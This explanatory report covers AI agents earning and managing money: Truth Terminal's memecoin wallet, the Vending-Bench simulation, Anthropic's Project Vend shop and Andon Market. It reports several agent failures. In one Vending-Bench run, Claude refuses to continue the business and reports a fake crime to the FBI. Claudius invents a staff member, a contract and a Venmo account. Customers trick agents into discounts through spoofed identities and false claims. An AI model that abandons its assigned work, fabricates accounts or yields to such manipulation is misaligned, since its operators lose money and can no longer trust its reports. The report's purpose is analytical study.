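# AI agents earning and managing money: Truth Terminal, Project Vend and Vending-Bench

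## 2024: Truth Terminal, the Andreessen grant and the GOAT memecoin

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as sending messages or setting prices. Since 2024, several people and companies have given agents money or a business to run and published what happened. Three cases often come up in arguments about whether AI can make money by itself. Truth Terminal was a chatbot on the social network X whose cryptocurrency wallet grew to millions of dollars on paper in 2024. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, which lost money. Vending-Bench, also from 2025, is a simulated vending business that researchers use to rank models by how much money they end with.

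People have cited Truth Terminal in particular as evidence that an AI can already gather money without human help. If true, this would matter a good deal, because an agent with its own income could pay for its own computers and would depend less on the people who run it. But headlines about AI and money tend to mix up separate questions, so it helps to ask in every case where the money came from, who carried out the transactions and who approved them, what was left after costs, and whether the same thing would happen again if somebody else tried it.

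A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token that someone makes around a joke, with no business or asset behind it. Its market capitalisation is the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. The paper value of a holding is its value at that same price, which may be far more than selling it would bring.

### How Andy Ayrey made the bot, and what he controlled

Andy Ayrey, the bot's maker, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to Helm's reporting for the technology news site The Information. In early 2024, while experimenting with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, Ayrey set two copies of it talking to each other endlessly and stored the results on a website, Infinite Backrooms. There were 9,000 conversations in total, according to his 2025 interview with the online magazine Pirate Wires. In one of them, the two copies made up a religion around "goatse",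 an obscene picture that had circulated on early internet forums. Ayrey then wrote a paper about this religion with Claude's help.

Truth Terminal came out of that material. According to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), Ayrey took Llama 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on his own conversations with Claude Opus. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a clone of himself, but a mistake in his code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused him something. The result was a crude, attention-seeking joker fixated on goatse. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, the model wrote commands into a simulated computer terminal, including one that sent a message to X. The account started on 17 June 2024.

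Ayrey's statements suggest that the model wrote all of Truth Terminal's posts while he helped decide which ones the public saw. In a statement that appears in The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, he said that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he put no messages into its prompts. Lazar reports that he also filtered out racist material and chose which posts the bot would reply to. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing among the different continuations that the model produced, saying "I select branches on this". Such selection is a large part of the work of running an account that depends on being funny.

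Ayrey ran Truth Terminal's wallets. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its funds, but Lazar points out that this was futile because the bot could move money only through Ayrey.

### The $50,000 grant

According to Helm, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), began following the bot when it had a few dozen followers. Ayrey had posted a picture of the bot's plans for a hypothetical $5 million, and on 8 July 2024 Andreessen posted a call to free the bot. A public negotiation followed. Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* quotes the bot's budget, which included $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up". The bot also requested its own processor and a token of appreciation for its creator. According to International Business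 Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot posted a bitcoin address, Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, and Ayrey confirmed that the money had arrived.

Andreessen later called the payment a personal, unconditional "research grant" to the bot "and its creator", in a statement that DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reproduces. The same article notes that Ayrey had set up the bitcoin wallet, so the money went from one man to another. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew this and that both men were playing along with a good story. That seems right about who received the money, but the bot deserves some credit for the gift, because Andreessen enjoyed its posts and Ayrey would hardly have got $50,000 from him that week without them.

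Truth Terminal pitched a token launch to Andreessen while the grant was still being negotiated, according to an exchange quoted by Squiffs. The idea therefore came before the funding, although Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, the notes to an episode of their podcast, write that the funding "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token". The grant and the pitch did bring the bot attention. Once it had mentioned an official token, users began interacting with the account repeatedly in the hope of qualifying for it.

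### How GOAT came to be worth something

For three months the token plan led only to a single post about a coin with the ticker $TRUTH. Then, late on 10 October 2024, the bot posted about an imaginary species it named Goatseus Maximus. According to the times given in *Truth Terminal*, about an hour later an X user showed the bot a new token of the same name, with the ticker GOAT. About two hours later Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed GOAT and whether it would buy any, and twelve minutes after that the bot replied that it endorsed the coin.

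An anonymous person, not Ayrey or the bot, created GOAT on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain in a few minutes. Squiffs reports that traders who had already bought GOAT pressed the bot to talk about it, and its market capitalisation went from $4,000 at launch to $19 million. One user asked the bot for a Solana address so that people could send it some GOAT. The bot gave one, and the tokens arrived. According to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) by Arkham, a company that tracks blockchain wallets, the wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT by 15 October, worth some $635,000 on paper. Arkham attributes the holding to users who sent tokens in.

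The evidence suggests that Truth Terminal did not invest Andreessen's grant in GOAT, though some accounts say it did. The grant went to a bitcoin wallet in July, while the GOAT came as gifts to a separate Solana wallet in October. GOAT was bought once through Truth Terminal's wallet, in January 2025, but with the proceeds of another donated memecoin. That purchase may be the source of the confusion.

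A misunderstanding gave GOAT's price its biggest push. On 15 October, an X account that warns of AI dangers posted that Andreessen had sent $50,000 to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild", and that the agent had now spawned a crypto worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean the AI had created the coin. DL News reports that GOAT's price had doubled by the end of the day. The same day, Andreessen said he had no part in GOAT and owned none of it.

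### Paper value and money

On 20 October GOAT reached $0.52. At that price the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth just over $1.0 million, which is the basis for the phrase "first AI millionaire". The same day the bot misspelled the word "groups" in a post. Traders who believed an AI could not make a typing error concluded that a human was writing the posts, and they sold. GOAT fell by nearly 60%. A few days later it traded at $0.85, with a market capitalisation of almost $900 million.

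| Date (2024) | GOAT price | Paper value of 1.93m GOAT | Source for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | about $0.33 | $635,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October | $0.52 | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 21 October | $0.21 | $405,000 | The Defiant |
| Peak before 25 October | $0.85 | $1.6 million | Lazar |

The $1 million and $900 million figures come from different days, though they are often quoted together as if the bot had made the larger sum. The bot held only about 0.2% of all GOAT. More importantly, neither figure is money that anyone earned. If someone issues a billion tokens of a new coin and sells one to a friend for 50 cents, the market capitalisation at that last traded price is $500 million. The issuer then has about $500 million on paper, although only 50 cents has changed hands.

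GOAT had real buyers, so its case was less extreme, but a large holder still could not count on selling at the last price. Memecoins trade largely in automated pools, each holding some of the token and some money. In the usual design, the price is the money in the pool divided by the tokens in it, and the product of the two amounts stays constant. If a pool holds T tokens and someone sells s more into it, the seller receives, before fees, a fraction T/(T + s) of what those tokens were worth at the last price. Selling 1.93 million GOAT would therefore bring 84% of that value in a hypothetical pool of 10 million tokens, and 51% in a pool of 2 million. The proceeds could be lower still if other holders saw Truth Terminal selling and sold too.

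Lazar thought in October 2024 that the bot could probably have sold its GOAT and kept "a good chunk of that value". That is plausible for a holding of 0.2% of the supply, but much less so for the rest of the wallet. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* counted more than 300 tokens in it less than two weeks after GOAT launched, most of them without any real value. People sent them as advertising, since anyone who looked up the famous wallet would see the new coin's name. Fans created one of these tokens, SCOOP, from a sketch of a memecoin they found in the old Infinite Backrooms logs, and sent the bot half the supply, as specified in the log. That gift was worth over $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later the same day, though the bot probably could not have sold half the supply for anything near those amounts.

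### Three readings of the case

In the interpretation that went viral, an AI manipulated people into giving it resources. *Truth Terminal* takes a version of this view and concludes that AI "can successfully manipulate markets". Some evidence supports it. After the grant, the bot posted a list of goals, quoted by Daily Dot, that included a token launch to raise $5 million. Three months later it was rich in tokens. When it briefly endorsed another coin, $Russell, on 21 October, the price rose 30% within hours. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, by sheer humour and stickiness, to act on its behalf.

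But the bot's list of goals is weak evidence that it had a plan, because very little came of them. It had $50,000 in backing and had said it wanted to launch a coin, yet in three months it launched none. A stranger made the coin that eventually appeared, traders who already owned it sought the bot's endorsement, and Ayrey asked the bot about it. People also influenced the bot. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that it once promoted a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Nor was the bot manipulating the people who filled its wallet with their own new coins, who were doing much the same thing as a company that sends free shoes to a celebrity.

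A second reading is that this is a story about crypto and offers little evidence about AI. Protos comes close to it, calling the viral version fake news that succeeded by confirming what crypto traders and AI enthusiasts already hoped or feared. In this view, the bot was a mascot and did not raise capital itself. Memecoin traders always need something new to be excited about. They had already made fortunes for the owners of photogenic animals, and in October 2024 they found a foul-mouthed chatbot. DL News compares it to Moo Deng, a baby hippopotamus in a Thai zoo whose namesake token had a market value of $90 million that same week.

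The comparison is accurate about the money, but unlike the hippopotamus, the bot could answer when traders asked for an endorsement. Its replies, which its maker did not write, moved prices.

Lazar says the AIs in this case were not acting "wholly autonomously", and he calls Ayrey the agent's agent. He is interested in the chain of interactions. Truth Terminal had been trading messages with another AI account, Fi, which had a coin of its own. Swarms of simpler bots on X were looking for popular jokes and promoting coins named after them, and people joined in at every stage. Lazar takes this as an early sign of an economy in which AI agents take part. He expects such agents to be odd and hard to predict, unlike the cold calculators economists had imagined. He worries about sudden crashes like those caused by high-speed trading programs, and about agents moving from memecoins to ordinary shares.

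This is the most defensible of the three, partly because it claims the least about what happened in 2024. But it is a forecast, and one episode in a highly volatile market can do little to confirm it. The typing error is perhaps Lazar's best evidence. Human traders misread a language model's trivial slip, which cut the token's market capitalisation by more than $150 million in a day.

### What became of the wallet

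Ayrey personally held 1.25 million GOAT, which others had given him. He said he had made no trades since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* also reports that he promised to leave the bot's holdings alone until he could hand the wallet to a trust or similar body. Amid the attention, a hacker in Australia got into his accounts and used the access to swindle people, he told Pirate Wires. He eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's conversations about crypto.

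By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token. Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, puts their paper value at $43 million but notes that nobody could readily sell them without more or less killing the projects behind them. A single donated token, BORI, made up more than $25 million of the total. Lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to the bot without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on value that existed only on paper.

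They responded by setting up a foundation, which took over the wallets and the intellectual property. Ayrey also assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to act as the bot's agents and advocates, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). He described the arrangement as a temporary guardianship, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal autonomous. In the meantime, it made the human role in the bot's finances more formal.

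In the one large sale on record, Ayrey and a finance committee sold part of the wallet's substantial holding of Fartcoin, another memecoin that the bot's posts had inspired. They discussed how to sell without hurting the market and accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the price. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* dates the deal to 21 January. Vasileva reports that about 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet. At $1.45 each, the market price two days later, they would be worth about $22 million, but Ayrey does not seem to have disclosed what the buyer paid. The news still moved prices. CoinGape reports that Fartcoin fell by more than 16% over the 24 hours to 23 January, while GOAT, which the foundation had bought with part of the proceeds, rose by 16%.

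The sale turned some of the gifts into spendable money, apparently enough for Ayrey to say that the foundation could now hire a team, make grants and buy computer hardware. People negotiated, approved and carried out the sale. The amount left after tax, legal fees and the cost of running the bot is unknown.

Andreessen gave the $50,000 in 2024 personally. In June 2025 his firm, a16z, awarded one of its open-source AI grants for work on "semi-autonomous agents". *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) this time lists Ayrey as the recipient, with the bot's account name in brackets. It specifies that the programme makes grants rather than investments, and does not state the amount.

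The foundation does not appear to have published accounts for 2026, but what its remaining tokens might be worth can be roughly estimated from Fartcoin's price. Fartcoin has fallen 92% from its peak of $2.48, according to *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026), a guide on a crypto trading site. That puts it at about 20 cents. After the private sale, the wallet still had about 5.1 million Fartcoin, then worth $7.4 million. If the foundation kept them all, they would be worth about $1 million at the lower price, and selling them would bring in less.

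It is doubtful that anyone could repeat the episode. Traders made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour, and very few did as well as GOAT and Fartcoin. Others have copied the appeal for donations. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a flood of requests from AI agents that beg for $20 and warn that they will be shut down without it. Some of the agents pose as children. Such bots are much less likely to find a donor like Andreessen, because he and the traders were responding largely to something they had not seen before.

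## Early 2025: a simulated vending machine and a real office shop

Truth Terminal's tokens were gifts, so the case is poor evidence on whether an AI can earn money by trading. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, took up that question in early 2025. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, considered several businesses and settled on vending machines. Backlund explained in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a new online shop may never get a visitor, but people walk past even a badly run vending machine. A vending machine therefore allows a quick test, but the test leaves out finding customers, which is a large part of most businesses.

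Backlund and Petersson (2025) created *Vending-Bench* to test whether language models can stay on course through a long series of easy tasks. They also wanted to measure the ability to acquire capital, because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require it. They admit that AI developers might train their models to do well on such a test and so strengthen the ability it was meant to monitor.

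### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its machine in place. It can search the web, send emails, and check its bank balance and storeroom. For physical jobs, it instructs a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker and can fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

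The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its own history (a token is a word or part of one), so it has to record anything it will need later in a notepad or one of two databases. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

To buy stock, the agent looks up real wholesalers and writes to them, but another language model, GPT-4o, generates the replies based on search results about the company. The goods arrive a few days after the order.

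The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, the number of units that would sell per day at that price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Petersson described the result as a "super simple linear model", which can be written as:

expected sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

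The numbers in this example, for a can of cola, are invented. The reference price is $2, base sales are 10 cans a day, the elasticity is −2, and the can costs $1 wholesale. At $2 the machine sells 10 cans a day and makes a $10 profit. A price of $2.50 is 25% above the reference price, so sales fall by 50% to 5 cans, and the profit is $7.50. At $1.50 the machine sells 15 cans and also makes $7.50. At $3 it sells none.

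The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month and the weather. A varied selection increases sales, but too many options cut them by up to half. The program also adds random noise and caps sales at the machine's stock. An agent can therefore do reasonably well by charging ordinary prices and keeping the machine full. The simulated customers cannot talk to the agent, so they cannot ask for discounts.

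### What the models earned

Each agent is scored on its net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale price. Every agent starts with $500, so its gain is its score minus $500.

| Operator | Mean net worth | Gain or loss on $500 | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | $2,217.93 | +$1,717.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $906.86 | +$406.86 | $369.05 |
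| Human (one run) | $844.05 | +$344.05 | $844.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | $594.02 | +$94.02 | $439.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | $373.36 | −$126.64 | $264.00 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | $335.46 | −$164.54 | $265.65 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained five times as much as the human. But the human baseline is one person, new to the task, who worked for five hours and completed 67 simulated days. Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 days on average, so it gained roughly $14 per simulated day, compared with the human's $5. By the same rough calculation, o3-mini made about $4 a day, less than the human, although it ranks above the human in the table.

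Most of the gain was also in unsold stock rather than cash. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one finished with more than the original $500 in the bank. Buying stock at the wholesale price leaves net worth unchanged, so the agents must have made profitable sales and then spent the proceeds on more stock. In its most successful run, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from the storeroom. Snacks are easier to value than memecoins, but they are only worth their wholesale price if someone eventually buys them. Measured by cash alone, the human did about as well as Sonnet.

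The score leaves out the cost of running the model, as Backlund confirmed in the interview, and the human's wages. The paper compared the models with one human novice, a fairly low bar, and not with an ordinary computer program. Backlund thought a fixed algorithm could do the basic job, but he expected that doing it very well would take more. In *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark in which one agent runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse, four of the five language models did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules.

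The 2,000-message limit also helped xAI's model Grok 4 take first place later in 2025. Grok 4 used fewer actions per day, so it fitted more days of sales into a run. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, calculated that it made about four times as much as the human in about five times as many days. Nobody had told the models about the limit, so Grok 4's pace may have suited the scoring by chance.

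### How the runs broke down

Every model had runs that went wrong, usually for the same small reason. A supplier's email would give a delivery date, the agent would try to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived, and the second agent would report an error. The models tended to conclude that something had gone badly wrong and act accordingly, where a person would have waited a few hours and tried again.

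In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the model also mistakenly believed that it would fail after ten days without sales; the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It wrote to a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it addressed a report of "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It then refused to continue, saying "The business is dead". CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* confirms that the emails never left the simulation.

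According to Petersson, the model tried to shut down and keep its remaining money, but he and Backlund had not built a way to do that. This makes its behaviour a little less absurd. The model listed $24 as stolen and $476 as its remaining balance. That balance matches Sonnet's lowest final score, so the benchmark's most famous failure probably cost $24, or twelve daily fees.

In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50.

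Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the models stopped selling. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day its sales stopped. Sonnet's window was full after 51 days on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 30,000.

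Nine averages are not much data, and the test only rules out a full context window as the whole explanation, without identifying the other causes. Petersson suggested that the scaffolding (the prompts, tools and procedures around the model) might have played a part, because the program sent the same reminder to continue the mission every time a model failed to use a tool. A model that treated its business as finished could receive that reminder hundreds of times. He added that a model that such reminders can confuse is still far from superintelligence, which seems fair.

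### Project Vend: the same business with real customers

Andon Labs was already doing safety tests for Anthropic, and its founders proposed a real version at one of their meetings. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's value, which runs from 13 March to 17 April.

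Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and secretly played the wholesaler. Claudius used an email tool to write to suppliers, without being told that the tool could not reach the outside world. The bank account it checked was an entry in Andon Labs' database.

Claudius made most of the business decisions, but people kept control of the money and could also stop a purchase. Backlund said he and his colleagues were lenient but would not order a $6,000 titanium cube just because someone had tricked the agent into asking for one. They once blocked an email offering someone at MIT up to $1 million for "state of the art NLP algorithms" (language-processing software) to put in the vending machine.

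The shop was popular with Anthropic's staff. Claudius quickly found two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had requested, and started a pre-order service when a customer suggested one. It also refused to sell methamphetamine. But the shop's net worth fell by about a fifth over the month, from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME. That loss presumably excludes the cost of running Claude and paying the engineers who looked after it.

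### Where the money went

The biggest single drop in the shop's net worth came from tungsten cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of the metal, which is so dense that even a small piece is heavy. Others asked for cubes too, and Claudius ordered about 40. It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold most of them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that cube sales on one day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. If the shop was worth about $1,000 at the time, it lost about $170 that day, which was most of the month's loss.

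Discounts also lost the shop money, though more slowly. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. At that rate, the shop loses money on any item marked up by less than a third. Staff also invented discount codes, one of which took 100% off, and appealed to fairness when a colleague had received a better deal. When someone pointed out that nearly every customer qualified for the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

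Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible for the experiment, told CBS News that a colleague got $200 out of Claudius by claiming it had already promised a discount. He did not say when this happened, but the shop lost about as much in its first month.

Claudius also missed easy chances to make money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The $85 profit would have covered about two-fifths of the month's loss. Claudius also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge beside the shop had it for free. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, adding 45 cents to the price of a citrus fruit.

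For a while, Claudius told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment service Venmo. Anthropic does not give a figure for the misdirected payments.

The strangest episode seems to have had little to do with money. On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another company and claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it emailed Anthropic's security team several times. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, recorded an imaginary meeting in which security explained that someone had altered it as a prank, and went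 back to normal.

Anthropic does not know what caused this or why it ended. It began like the breakdowns in the simulation, where a model got one fact wrong and made up a story based on it. Models in the simulation rarely recovered, but Claudius recovered after making up a second false story.

### Was it a helpful assistant in the wrong job?

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. It also blames inadequate scaffolding, since Claudius had poor search tools and no proper system for keeping track of its customers.

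The discounts fit the first explanation well. Claudius agreed with the argument against them but gave in again when the next person asked. The Irn-Bru offer fits badly, because an assistant too eager to please would surely have bought the man his drink. Helpfulness also doesn't explain why Claudius invented a payment account. The cubes seem to involve both problems, since Claudius was quick to oblige and did not check its costs. Related models also failed in the simulation, where no customer could ask them for anything.

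Later evidence supports both parts of the explanation but doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, showed it what it had paid for each item and made it research prices before quoting them. According to Anthropic's December follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss became rare, but Claudius remained eager to please. By then the staff had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have helped the shop even without these changes.

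Anthropic concluded from the first month that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon", because most of the mistakes looked fixable and an AI only has to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases. In *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, Al-Sibai objects to the company's claim that Claudius came close to success, and argues that everything about the experiment shows how bad AI is at managing things in the real world.

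Al-Sibai is right about the result. The shop lost a fifth of its value in a month, despite a prime spot in an office full of curious customers, and was not close to success. Anthropic's argument is a forecast about later models and better tools, which the first month could not test. Nobody compared the cost of Claudius with the cost of a human manager, and no human ran the same shop. The month did show that people could take instructions from an AI about what to order and stock, which is a small part of a middle manager's job.

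It is harder to say how much allowance to make for the customers, who were Anthropic employees. They knew how language models work, and they started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. The programmer Simon Willison asked who wouldn't be tempted to trick a vending machine into giving away tungsten cubes. Petersson thought the simulation was probably more realistic than an AI company's office, at least for a machine whose customers did not know an AI ran it. Backlund was less sure, because he expected people to play tricks on any AI agent they could chat with. Backlund's view seems safer for a shop that takes requests and negotiates prices by chat, because customers can ask for the discount a colleague got without understanding language models.

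## Mid-2025 to late 2026: AI-run shops with more tools, money and staff

After the first month of Project Vend, Andon Labs put AI-run vending machines into more offices. By late August 2025 it had seven, all at AI companies or firms close to the field, and more than 500 people had used them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) puts total sales at over $14,000, which is about $2,000 a machine. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help them.

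One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything, including special orders, cost $1. It offered one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but the loss was only on paper, because the shop could never have supplied the goods. When somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was affordable, the agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

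In another case, people set up a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and talked an agent into selling MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase. The machines' real losses were therefore modest partly because of human checks.

### Project Vend's second phase

Anthropic's shop improved a good deal in the second half of 2025. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic gave it customer records, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. When a customer asked for something new, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before it replied. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic. Claudius could also send a payment link and collect the money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked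 every purchase.

Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London. Anthropic admitted, however, that the business still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests. In one message, Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and said the shop was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 quarterly target. This understated the shortfall by $63.55, based on Cash's own figures.

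Cash's record as a manager was mixed. After it arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One extra full refund cancels out the saving from avoiding four 25% discounts on items of the same price, though some of the refunds may have been owed to customers anyway. When Claudius asked for permission to be lenient with a customer, Cash refused more than a hundred times but agreed about eight times as often. The two also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of its CEO, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

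A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Tungsten cubes had caused the biggest losses in the first month, but Clothius made money on some of them after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

Anthropic considers the compulsory price checks one of the most useful changes. It also thinks Clothius worked better than Cash because Clothius's job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Both judgements are plausible, but the project was not designed to test them. Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the prompts and the number of agents over the same months, and does not describe running an unchanged shop alongside for comparison. Its profit chart combines all the locations, so new machines with new customers could change the total even if Claudius did nothing differently.

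Anthropic also does not state whether the profits account for human labour or the cost of running the models. They may account for some labour, because Andon Labs charged its agents a fee for help with ordering and restocking. They very probably leave out the pay of the engineers who kept rewriting the prompts and of the Andon Labs staff who read almost every customer conversation. These costs would far exceed the takings. If the seven machines of August 2025 had earned a gross margin of 30%, their $14,000 in sales would have yielded $4,200, which is less than an engineer in San Francisco earns in a month.

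### Honest customers and tricksters

According to Anthropic, Claudius became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith but was still easy for others to fool. After its own staff lost interest in fooling the shop, the company handed control of Claudius to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tried the setups from both phases in their newsroom and also found ways to get things for free. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) adds that the manipulation happened quickly.

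Reporters writing a story had good reason to make the agent look foolish, but Backlund had expected ordinary customers to try tricks too. The better margins at Anthropic came from customers who had mostly stopped trying to trick the agent, so those margins are weak evidence of how it would do among strangers.

Claudius could also get into trouble without anyone cheating it. A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. It was about to take this risk for no fee, at a price it had guessed from the middle of a range. The contract would also have been illegal under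 the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such deals. Cash called it off only after another member of staff mentioned the law.

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, it accepted one person's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted and announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new CEO.

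Price checks work well against ordinary mistakes because every sale needs the same check. They help much less against tricks and odd proposals, because a checklist written in response to one may not cover the next.

In June 2026 Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he no longer thought humans could do much better. This could well be true of a small fridge with familiar customers, since there is little left to improve, but nobody seems to have given a human the same shop to compare. Fortune's description of a business run "with no human input" is harder to accept, because people stocked the shelves and approved the purchases.

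### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a boutique called Andon Market in its own premises on Union Street in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages the shop. Backlund and Petersson signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna to make a profit. Luna found contractors and painters, chose the stock, and interviewed and hired the staff. It paid one attendant $24 an hour and two others $22.

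The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks, on sales of about $2,000, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Luna bought far too many candles. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them as merchandise, and made such bad scheduling mistakes that the shop closed for three days.

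Even a much better manager would have had trouble covering the rent. Suppose the shop opens eight hours a day, every day, with one attendant at $22 an hour. Wages are then about $5,300 in a 30-day month, and wages plus rent are about $12,800. If half of every sale is gross profit, the shop must sell about $850 of goods a day to break even, or about 30 of its $28 mugs. The opening hours and margin are assumptions, but the rent is the actual figure the founders agreed to before Luna took over.

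The founders also handicapped the shop by leaving out price tags, so that customers would have to pick up a telephone receiver and ask Luna what things cost. The store lead, Felix Johnson, told Axios, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). A business that needed the money would be unlikely to operate this way, so the early losses only partly reflect Luna's ability.

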